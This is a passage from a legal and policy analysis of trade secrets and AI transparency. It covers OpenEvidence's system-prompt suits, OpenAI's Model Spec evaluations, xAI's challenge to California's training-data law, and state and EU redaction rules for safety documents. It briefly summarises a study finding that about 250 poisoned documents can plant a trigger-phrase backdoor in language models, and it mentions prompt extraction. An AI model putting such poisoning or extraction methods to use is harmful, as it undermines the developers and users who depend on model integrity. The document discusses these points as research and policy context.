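The dispute ended without resolving the question. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew its suit against Pathway in October 2025. It planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week later, OpenEvidence told a court that it had settled a third suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported that the remaining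 case ended in October 2026. Steptoe recounts that OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim in this dispute and kept its claim for breach of contract.

Judge Lin's later ruling in xAI's suit against OpenAI, issued in June 2026, concerned hiring and source code. Researchers who obtained a medical chatbot's system prompt, and wanted to publish it because doctors rely on the product, therefore still could not be sure that publishing it was lawful.

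### What stays private at companies that publish

The prompts of specialised products are a large gap in the public record. Chan argues that specifications from businesses that build on a model could be more useful than the developer's, because those businesses know more about matters such as how to handle a particular legal question. A doctor cannot learn from the Model Spec what instructions a medical chatbot runs on.

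OpenAI also adds its own system messages, which outrank instructions from users and from the businesses that build on its models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that those businesses may not know these messages exist or what they contain, but it commits the company to further transparency when the messages significantly change a model's behaviour.

Training methods are also left out. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", and says it omits the exact training recipe for a behaviour because recipes change even when the desired behaviour does not. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep these methods secret. Chan notes that techniques for making a model follow a specification also make it more useful, so they give a developer an advantage over its competitors.

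OpenAI also leaves out some of its internal policy distinctions. These presumably include guidelines for human raters, the people who judge a model's answers during training. The guidelines matter because a specification often needs interpretation. For instance, a specification may require a model to check with the user before doing something risky, and the guidelines would show how risky an action has to be before the model must check.

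Some OpenAI models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users see at most a summary. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI says it hides the reasoning because it may include content that violates OpenAI's policies, and for "competitive reasons", presumably because a rival could train its own model on the text. Companies rarely admit a commercial motive so plainly. Hiding the reasoning also deprives outsiders of good evidence about why a model broke a rule.

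OpenAI publishes some data on how well its models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the specification. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three, so the model should write one. An automated grader scores each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, the best result. The newest model in the test, GPT-5.4 Thinking, complied 87% of the time.

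Because OpenAI released the prompts, outsiders can repeat the test. But the test is rough, with fewer than three prompts per clause on average. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts cover simple, everyday conversations in text and include no deliberate attempts to trick the model. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, was also the top scorer and might favour its own answers.

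OpenAI uses other, internal evaluations to test how its models handle images and carry out tasks on their own. Deleting the wrong files does more damage than mishandling a writing request, so these private results may well be more important. Chan found a similar gap in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a model for programming. The report discusses how to prevent data destruction, but does not clearly include a test of whether the model pauses to ask for approval when it should.

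Chan recommends that developers publish results for every behaviour in their specifications, including results from after release, and describe serious violations. Some of this information would be commercially sensitive, and some could help attackers, who might evade a safety filter more easily if they knew which signals the developer monitors. Neither concern seems a strong reason to withhold a compliance rate alone.

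### Publishing what is cheap to reveal

A company publishes a document when it gains more from publication than from secrecy, so the documents companies have released are likely to be the ones they had least reason to hide. Trade secret law may therefore still deter publication, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have published their specifications. A specification is a good candidate for release because users can discover much of its content by talking to the model. OpenAI is unlikely to have invited competitors to copy the Model Spec if it thought the text gave it an important advantage.

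xAI shows how selective this can be. It publishes Grok's system prompts while fighting California's disclosure law for training data. The most likely explanation is that competitors would learn more from the data.

The same kind of document can also be worth more to one company than to another. Anthropic can publish its prompts and still keep its weights and training methods secret. A company selling a specialised product may depend more on its prompt, which would explain why OpenEvidence wanted to protect its own. According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law, Hrdy remarked when OpenEvidence sued Pathway that nobody yet knew what AI companies would regard as their crown jewels.

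OpenAI has taken a small risk by publishing promises that critics can quote against it and test results that include failures. This is some evidence that embarrassment and fear of liability are not its only reasons for keeping other things secret. It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI also wants to keep information from competitors, since neither the promises nor the results would help anyone build a better model.

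System prompts are a harder case because their legal protection is doubtful. If users can obtain a prompt anyway, its owner loses little legal protection by publishing it. Trade secret law could therefore explain why companies publish prompts but withhold training methods. Competition alone could also explain it, because a prompt that rivals can easily obtain has little commercial value. A clear ruling could help to separate the two explanations. If a court decided that obtaining a prompt in breach of the terms of use was misappropriation, and companies then stopped publishing their prompts, the law would be the likely cause.

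## Can a government require disclosure of information claimed as a trade secret?

A government can require a company to publish information it regards as a trade secret, but the US Constitution limits this power in two ways. Trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay for a secret it forces a company to reveal. Companies also have some right not to speak, which can make a disclosure law invalid even if it exposes no secrets. xAI is relying on both limits in *xAI v. Bonta*, its lawsuit against California's attorney general over the state's training data law.

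### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians, even for free, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers systems released since January 2022, almost three years before the governor signed it.

The summary must address twelve topics. Developers must identify the sources or owners of their datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and give the approximate number of data points and their types. They must say whether the data includes copyrighted or similarly protected material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information, and whether they bought or licensed the data. They must also say how they cleaned or processed the data, when they collected it, when they first used it, and whether they used synthetic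 data (data generated artificially for training).

AB 2013 exempts certain systems for security, aviation and national defence, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. It also doesn't define "high-level", so it's unclear whether a developer could just write "public websites" or would have to name them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that the attorney general had issued no guidance on this and would probably have to enforce the law through a separate statute on unfair competition.

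OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have posted summaries of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI groups the data for its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI also names only broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. Sokhansanj describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as general, OpenAI's particularly so.

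xAI posted its summary on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued. It says this summary reveals no trade secrets, but that California might demand more. The state has declined to rule out action against xAI, which was enough for the court to let the company bring its case.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

The government's duty to pay comes from the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. A state that builds a road across someone's land has plainly taken the land, which lawyers call a per se taking. If the state only restricts what the owner can do with the land, a court has to decide whether the restriction goes far enough to count as a regulatory taking.

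xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that AB 2013 is both. Its per se argument is that the whole value of a trade secret lies in excluding other people from it, so forced publication destroys the property completely. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won with this argument in a trade secret case. He also points out that the state would not acquire anything that it could possess or control, because a published secret stops being a secret.

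A recent decision makes the per se argument especially difficult in California. Oregon required drug manufacturers to report pricing information to the state, which could publish even trade secrets if the public interest required it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers both states, treated the law as a possible regulatory taking rather than a per se taking, and ruled for Oregon. However, the manufacturers had challenged the law as a whole, and Oregon had not disclosed any trade secrets, as Inverse Condemnation notes. xAI is challenging AB 2013 as it applies to xAI, so its claim depends more on which secrets it would have to reveal.

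To decide whether a regulation is a taking, courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central*, a 1978 Supreme Court case: the economic harm to the owner, the character of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning what the owner could fairly count on when it invested.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 pesticide case, established that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the federal Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. Congress later let the agency disclose much of this data and use it to assess other companies' products. Whether that was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data, because the date affected what the company could expect the agency to do with it.

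| When Monsanto submitted the data | What federal pesticide law said at the time | A taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Made no promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Promised to keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Told companies that the agency could use and disclose the data | No |

The Supreme Court did not block the pesticide law, even for the middle period, because Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government afterwards. xAI argues that a court should block AB 2013 because California has provided no way to compensate the company.

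The case that helps xAI most is *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a 2002 decision by a federal appeals court in Boston. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. The court held that this was a taking. It found that the lists would make brands much easier to copy, and that the state needed to show more than a possible benefit before destroying valuable secrets. The decision does not bind California courts, but it shows that a disclosure law can fail even for a product as dangerous as cigarettes.

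### Applying the three factors to xAI

On economic harm, xAI argues that if competitors learned it had data they lacked, they would get that data. For example, many developers training a model on legal text would use the courts' own websites, but some might find useful material in less obvious places. A competitor that learned of these places could use them too. xAI makes similar claims about the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them.

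California replies that AB 2013 asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish. In Hattingh's example, a developer with a new rule for filtering data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries support this, since neither company seems to have revealed much. xAI's economic harm is probably slight if California accepts summaries like theirs, but its position looks more like Philip Morris's if the state demands a list of every source.

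xAI's argument about expectations is stronger for some of its models than for others. The company began developing models in early 2023, before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. It released Grok-1 in November 2023, so it could not have known about the law when it chose the data. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, after the governor had signed the bill. A court that followed *Monsanto* closely might therefore treat the models differently, although xAI may have trained the later ones partly on data it had collected earlier.

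Even for Grok-1, California has a good argument. General trade secret law already protected Monsanto's data before 1972, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough unless the government had specifically promised secrecy. No such promise covered summaries of AI training data in 2023. Hattingh adds that California already required disclosures about products from cookware to pesticides, and that a developer in a new industry should have expected regulation to follow.

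xAI could answer that *Monsanto* was about data the company had voluntarily given to a regulator, in an industry that governments had regulated heavily for years. xAI had not given its data to anyone, and generative AI was barely regulated in 2023. This seems a fair distinction. It makes the older models the most promising part of xAI's takings claim, but also the part with the least at stake, since few competitors would still want to copy Grok-1.

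The character of the government's action depends mainly on what the public gains. xAI says that consumers care how well a model performs, not what data it was trained on, and that AB 2013 would mainly benefit competitors. Hattingh responds that training data can reveal biases and privacy problems, and that researchers and journalists can interpret it for everyone else. He concedes that the public interest is less obvious than for a food label, and that the state could serve some of that interest by having developers report to a regulator instead of the public.

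xAI argues that the summary would be useless to consumers but extremely useful to competitors, while California argues that it would help consumers without revealing anything valuable to competitors. Each side's two claims are in tension, but both sides could be right about particular facts. The name of an obscure dataset means nothing to most users, but a competitor with a large engineering team can exploit it. A statement that a company trains on users' conversations matters to users and gives competitors little information.

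California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for the pesticide data that Monsanto submitted after 1978. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit that could justify a taking, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A court would have to decide which of the two products a chatbot more closely resembles. The argument does not work well for models that xAI had already released, because the company could no longer choose to stay out of the market.

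### Why the judge refused an injunction

xAI asked Judge Jesus Bernal to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it until the case was over. He refused on March 4, 2026. On the takings claim he did not need to settle any of the arguments about expectations or public benefit, because xAI had not shown that it had a trade secret at stake.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI said differences between developers' datasets matter for competition, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets. According to Nathan and colleagues, he found that xAI's "generalized, abstract" pleading prevented him from ruling in its favour at that stage.

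Pathway Medical had made the same objection to OpenEvidence's claim over its system prompt. Owners hesitate to describe a secret in court, but they can ask to file the description under seal, so that only the judge and the other side's lawyers see it. xAI may be able to strengthen its claim this way if the case continues. But a company cannot defeat a disclosure law just by declaring everything about a subject secret.

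### Compelled speech

xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. This claim does not depend on whether the information is a trade secret. It depends largely on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | What the government must show | Position in *xAI v. Bonta* |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a law that closely fits it | xAI's preferred test |
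| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary | The test Judge Bernal applied |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | For factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures: a reasonable relationship to a substantial interest, and no undue burden | California's preferred test |

The two less demanding tests apply to commercial speech. The standard example is an advertisement, and xAI says its summary would not propose a sale to anyone. Bernal read the category more broadly and found that the summaries would probably qualify because they help people choose between models. He also found it hard to believe xAI's contention that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. But he thought there was not yet enough evidence to say whether AB 2013 went further than necessary. He gave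 xAI a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which is less than the likelihood required for an injunction.

On appeal, xAI objected to giving California the benefit of this doubt. According to the summary of its brief in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", and that the judge had speculated that the state might justify the law later. The objection is serious because under intermediate scrutiny the government normally has to justify its own law.

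xAI also compares AB 2013 to another California law, which required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content. The Ninth Circuit ruled against that law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in 2024. In a brief supporting California, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) replies that those reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on divisive subjects, such as what counts as hate speech. Under AB 2013 a developer reports facts about its product, in its own words, much as a food company lists ingredients.

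Comparing training data to ingredients helps California against xAI's First Amendment claim, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology point out that xAI's own lawyer made the comparison at the February hearing. But xAI was making a different point, and the comparison may help its Fifth Amendment claim, because a recipe can be a trade secret and the ingredient lists in *Philip Morris* were one reason that Massachusetts lost.

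xAI argues, too, that California is targeting particular viewpoints, since it exempts some kinds of models and wants to expose biased data. Bernal rejected this. He noted that the phrase xAI quoted about datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the statute or a legislator. The exemptions also seem a weak basis for the claim, since a model for flying aircraft does not express a political viewpoint.

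The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The question is hard for California because almost any fact about a product might interest some consumer. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force. A decision would settle only whether xAI gets an injunction while the case continues.

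The court's reasoning could still affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers are more worried about a broad First Amendment ruling than about xAI's takings claim. A legislature can avoid most takings problems by exempting trade secrets, as several states' AI safety laws do. An exemption would not solve a free speech problem, because a developer forced to publish a safety plan is still compelled to speak even if it can leave out every secret. A broad ruling would therefore give opponents of AB 2013 a way to attack laws that don't touch trade secrets. Supporters of AB 2013 quoted by Transformer think xAI will probably lose.

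### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, which should take account of trade secrets, according to the Act's recitals. Unlike California, the EU has specified how much detail is enough, in a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template calls for more detail about some sources than others.

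For data collected from the web, developers must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also name the large public datasets they used. For data licensed from copyright owners, they only have to say whether they have such licences and for what types of content. They report the amount of data in wide ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for text.

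This is a compromise between public and commercial interests. The EU protects the information that competitors would probably value most, such as private deals and exact quantities, and requires more detail about data from the open web, which competitors can also collect. Developers know in advance what they have to reveal and have less room to call an entire subject secret. The list of web domains is more specific than anything OpenAI or xAI has disclosed in California about where its public data comes from.

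European disclosure could also weaken trade secret claims in America, because a developer that publishes its main web sources in Europe could no longer claim the same list as a trade secret in California. The developer could still object to AB 2013 on free speech grounds.

### Do such general summaries tell outsiders anything useful?

Some answers are useful even without detail. A user who learns that a company trains on personal information, or on its customers' conversations, can decide what to type into the chatbot or choose another one. Users can also tell from the collection dates that a model may be out of date. Hattingh also thinks summaries could help outsiders judge the risks of contamination and data poisoning, but the published summaries are probably too general for that.

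Contamination occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it, so a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that researchers supporting California list this among the problems that undisclosed training data can hide. But if an evaluator wants to know whether a model trained on a test that has been on a public website since 2023, a developer's statement that it used "publicly available internet data" shows only that contamination is possible, which the evaluator already knew. Even a list of domains would not show whether the developer had filtered out the page containing the test.

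In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to make a model misbehave. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase, and that this number hardly changed as the models and their training data grew. Nobody could find 250 documents among billions by reading a summary of the data, but knowing that a developer relies heavily on websites anyone can edit would give some idea of the risk.

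Outsiders can learn much more from a dataset's name than from a general description, if they can examine the dataset themselves. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory investigated LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators. He found links to hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. People could then ask which models were trained on the collection, but only where developers had named it, and a developer that had reported using "public image data" would have avoided the question.

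The same limit affects artists. Popular AI explains that AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator who wonders whether Grok trained on a particular drawing may at best get a source and a range of dates to investigate. The current summaries are so broad that they may not even identify a specific source.

If California accepts more general summaries, AB 2013 is safer from a takings claim but less useful to the consumers whose interests are supposed to justify it under the First Amendment. The European template suggests that a government can ask for somewhat more detail without exposing a company's most valuable data. Naming large public datasets and major web sources would give researchers something to check, and it seems unlikely to harm developers much unless they have found a good public source that others have missed.

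### How today's promises limit tomorrow's laws

A disclosure law that promises confidentiality can make later laws more expensive, because a takings claim depends heavily on what the owner could reasonably expect. Suppose that in 2026 a state requires developers to publish their safety tests but promises to keep trade secrets confidential. A developer then spends $10 million on a new testing method. In 2029 the state decides that the public needs to see such methods and withdraws its promise. The developer would be in much the same position as Monsanto with the data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, and the state may have to compensate it. The state probably would not have to pay for methods developed after 2029.

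A legislature can reduce this problem by reserving the right to publish secrets later. In *Stolfi*, Judge Carlos Bea disagreed with his colleagues about free speech but agreed that the takings claim failed. According to the Ninth Circuit's summary of his opinion, he reasoned that no company could reasonably expect absolute protection in Oregon because the state's trade secret laws had long contained a public interest exception.

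The drug industry trade association PhRMA (2026) objects to this reasoning in its petition asking the Supreme Court to review the case. It says that under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a manufacturer could never bring a takings claim over its trade secrets. xAI similarly cites *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot avoid paying compensation by abolishing a property right that it recognises everywhere else. Both objections are strongest when a state changes the rules for existing information, and weaker when a company develops information after the state has announced that it may have to be disclosed, since *Monsanto* allows required disclosure in that situation.

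Early promises may do less lasting damage in AI than in an industry like pesticides, where a product can stay on the market for decades. Developers replace their models so often that a law limited to future models would soon cover most models in use. But datasets and testing methods can outlast the models they were made for. A developer might train a model in 2030 on data it selected in 2026, and argue that the rules of 2026 still protect its choices. Hattingh therefore thinks now is the best time for legislatures to decide what AI companies should expect to disclose, before the companies invest more in the belief that they can keep it secret.

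## What may companies redact from the safety documents the law requires?

SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks from AI, lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they have to publish. AB 2013, the state's training data law that xAI is challenging, has no trade secret exemption. New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same rule as SB 53. In all three states the developer decides what to remove, and no official has an explicit right to see the missing text. In the European Union, officials can see nearly everything, but the public may get only a summary.

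### What developers must publish in California

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Whenever such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise in their transparency reports how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far they involved outside evaluators.

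A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

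SB 53 does not require companies to publish their evaluation suites, system prompts or model specifications. A company that used 300 secret biology questions to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons could report the test and summarise the result without publishing or redacting any of the questions.

### How the redaction rule works

Developers can redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets and cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

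For example, a framework might say that the company measures the risk of biological weapons with "[testing procedure removed: trade secret]". Readers would learn what kind of information is missing and why, but not how much it matters. SB 53 doesn't say how detailed the justification for a redaction has to be. It also doesn't define a trade secret, so California's ordinary definition presumably applies.

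Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The redaction rule covers only published documents, so it doesn't entitle developers to black out parts of these summaries, although they decide what to put in them. The office must limit access to staff who need the information. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are employees' reports and companies' reports of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. The office can pass incident reports to other parts of government, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets.

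SB 53 does not require developers to send the state their unredacted frameworks. An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), would have given the attorney general access to them, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The attorney general could presumably still demand the full text during an investigation or lawsuit.

### New York and Illinois

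New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment weakened the rules on redacted text. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the original required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol while the model was in use and for five years afterward, and to send the published version to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* confirms that the final law matches California's on the grounds for redaction, the duty to justify redactions, and the five years for which developers must keep the unredacted text.

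New York's version is still somewhat stronger than California's. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. The bill also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make further rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The bill does not specify whether those copies must be unredacted. The office may consider the risk to trade secrets when it shares confidential reports with other agencies, but it does not have to.

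On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and large developers must register by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then compare what developers report, but the public would not see any more of it.

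Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its redaction rule from California. From 2028, it also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor and show it the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor read the documents on the developer's premises and forbidding notes or copies. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings.

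Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the state. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. Another part of the law exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests. The legislature therefore apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, but it gave them no express right to do so.

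### Whether federal law has changed this

Congress has not overridden these laws, although members of both chambers have proposed it. A House draft from June would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects state laws to still differ after November's elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

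Federal rules could also replace parts of the state laws without overriding them. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, but developers would still have to publish the same information. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of much more of its law, potentially including the redaction rule, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to watch for such a standard, since the review of new models that the president ordered in June is only voluntary.

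### Full documents for officials in Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. Apart from the public summary of training data, most of the information the Act requires goes to officials or to businesses that build on the model.

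The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model's risks, with redactions only where national security law requires them. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose release would weaken the developer's safeguards.

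Article 78 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. So if the AI Office held the full text of a framework published in California with redactions, it could not pass that text to California's attorney general without such an arrangement.

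The duty of confidence has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Margoni and King (2026) conclude that transparency and secrecy limit each other under the Act and that neither automatically prevails. The American state laws, by contrast, put no public-interest limit on trade secret redactions. But Article 5 mainly protects people from being sued for revealing a secret. Whether it would let the AI Office publish a developer's testing method because the public ought to know about it is less clear.

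| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Public sees | Framework and model reports | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus the audit report | Training data summary; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where necessary |
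| Developer can remove | Trade secrets; details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Same | Same | Under the Code, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Must explain removals | Yes, as far as the reason allows | Same | Same | No such duty in the Code |
| Full text kept | Five years | Five years | Five years; audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years | AI Office has access to it |
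| Outsiders with a right to the full text | None | None, unless the state makes new rules | Auditor | AI Office, from developers that signed the Code |

### Hattingh's criticism and the enacted laws

Hattingh's criticism, published in September 2025, was based only on draft bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. He argued that the public may need to know a genuine trade secret to understand a risk, as when a developer cannot describe a new testing procedure without revealing the secret. He also argued that developers can use doubtful trade secret claims to hide information they want to withhold for other reasons, because nobody checks the claims.

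The enacted laws do not solve the first problem, because all three states let developers redact any fact about a model's dangers that really is a trade secret, however important it is.

On the second problem, the final laws are worse than the drafts in one way. Hattingh noted that every bill except California's let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document, but New York and Illinois have since passed laws without that right. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), one of the state's earlier bills, proposed an annual audit, which the final law kept. The audit covers compliance with the redaction rule, so the auditor can object to redactions it considers unnecessary. Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge what is a trade secret. The ban on financial ties addresses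 part of this objection, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

A court could still disagree with a developer about what needs redacting, because the enacted laws allow only redactions that are actually necessary. Hattingh described the drafts as allowing any redaction the developer considered necessary. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, and a framework with unjustified redactions is arguably not compliant. A dishonest justification might also break the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

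The attorney general would have to suspect that a redaction was improper without seeing the text underneath. The $1 million penalty is also small for a large developer, at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, and a valuable testing method could easily be worth more. New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations, which is at most 0.6% of revenue.

### His two remedies

Hattingh's first remedy is a public-interest limit. A developer could not redact a trade secret if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact dangerous details on other grounds. In the biology example, it might have to explain the idea behind its new procedure but could redact the answer key to protect public safety.

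Such a limit has precedents. Hattingh cites a California statute that excludes some health and safety data from trade secret protection, and a Pennsylvania law on storage tanks that can require disclosure of trade secrets related to public health and safety. A proposed federal law on AI liability would offer developers a safe harbour if they published certain information, and would let them redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety.

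His second remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and the reasons for them to the attorney general, who would judge them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the claim or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a corrected version. Federal law on hazardous chemicals already lets the government challenge trade secret claims, and members of the public can petition it to do so. Some states have similar rules for fracking.

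No state has adopted either remedy. New York could come closest to the second without a new law, because its office can require developers to send it their frameworks and charges them fees to cover its costs. However, the power to require a framework does not let the office order a developer to restore missing text.

Hattingh considers the public-interest limit more important, partly because it would keep developers from expecting permanent secrecy, an expectation that could strengthen a later takings claim. But the limit would achieve little if only the developer applied it. In the fracking study, having to justify each claim did not stop companies from claiming more exemptions, which suggests that officials need to examine companies' reasons as well as collect them.

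Neither remedy covers information that a developer never writes down. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, and a summary can be vague enough to need no redactions. A developer that describes its test and removes two sentences has to justify both removals, while one that writes only "we test our models rigorously for biological risks" has nothing to justify. The redaction rule can therefore reward vagueness, and a stricter rule could reward it more. Hattingh accepts that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include. New York's requirement to describe procedures in detail addresses this problem better than a limit on redactions would.

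### The case for broad redaction rights

The strongest reason to allow redactions is that some details, such as the answer key to the biology questions or a description of how a company secures its weights, could help people cause harm. California's legislature gave similar reasons for exempting confidential reports from public records requests, saying that their release might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

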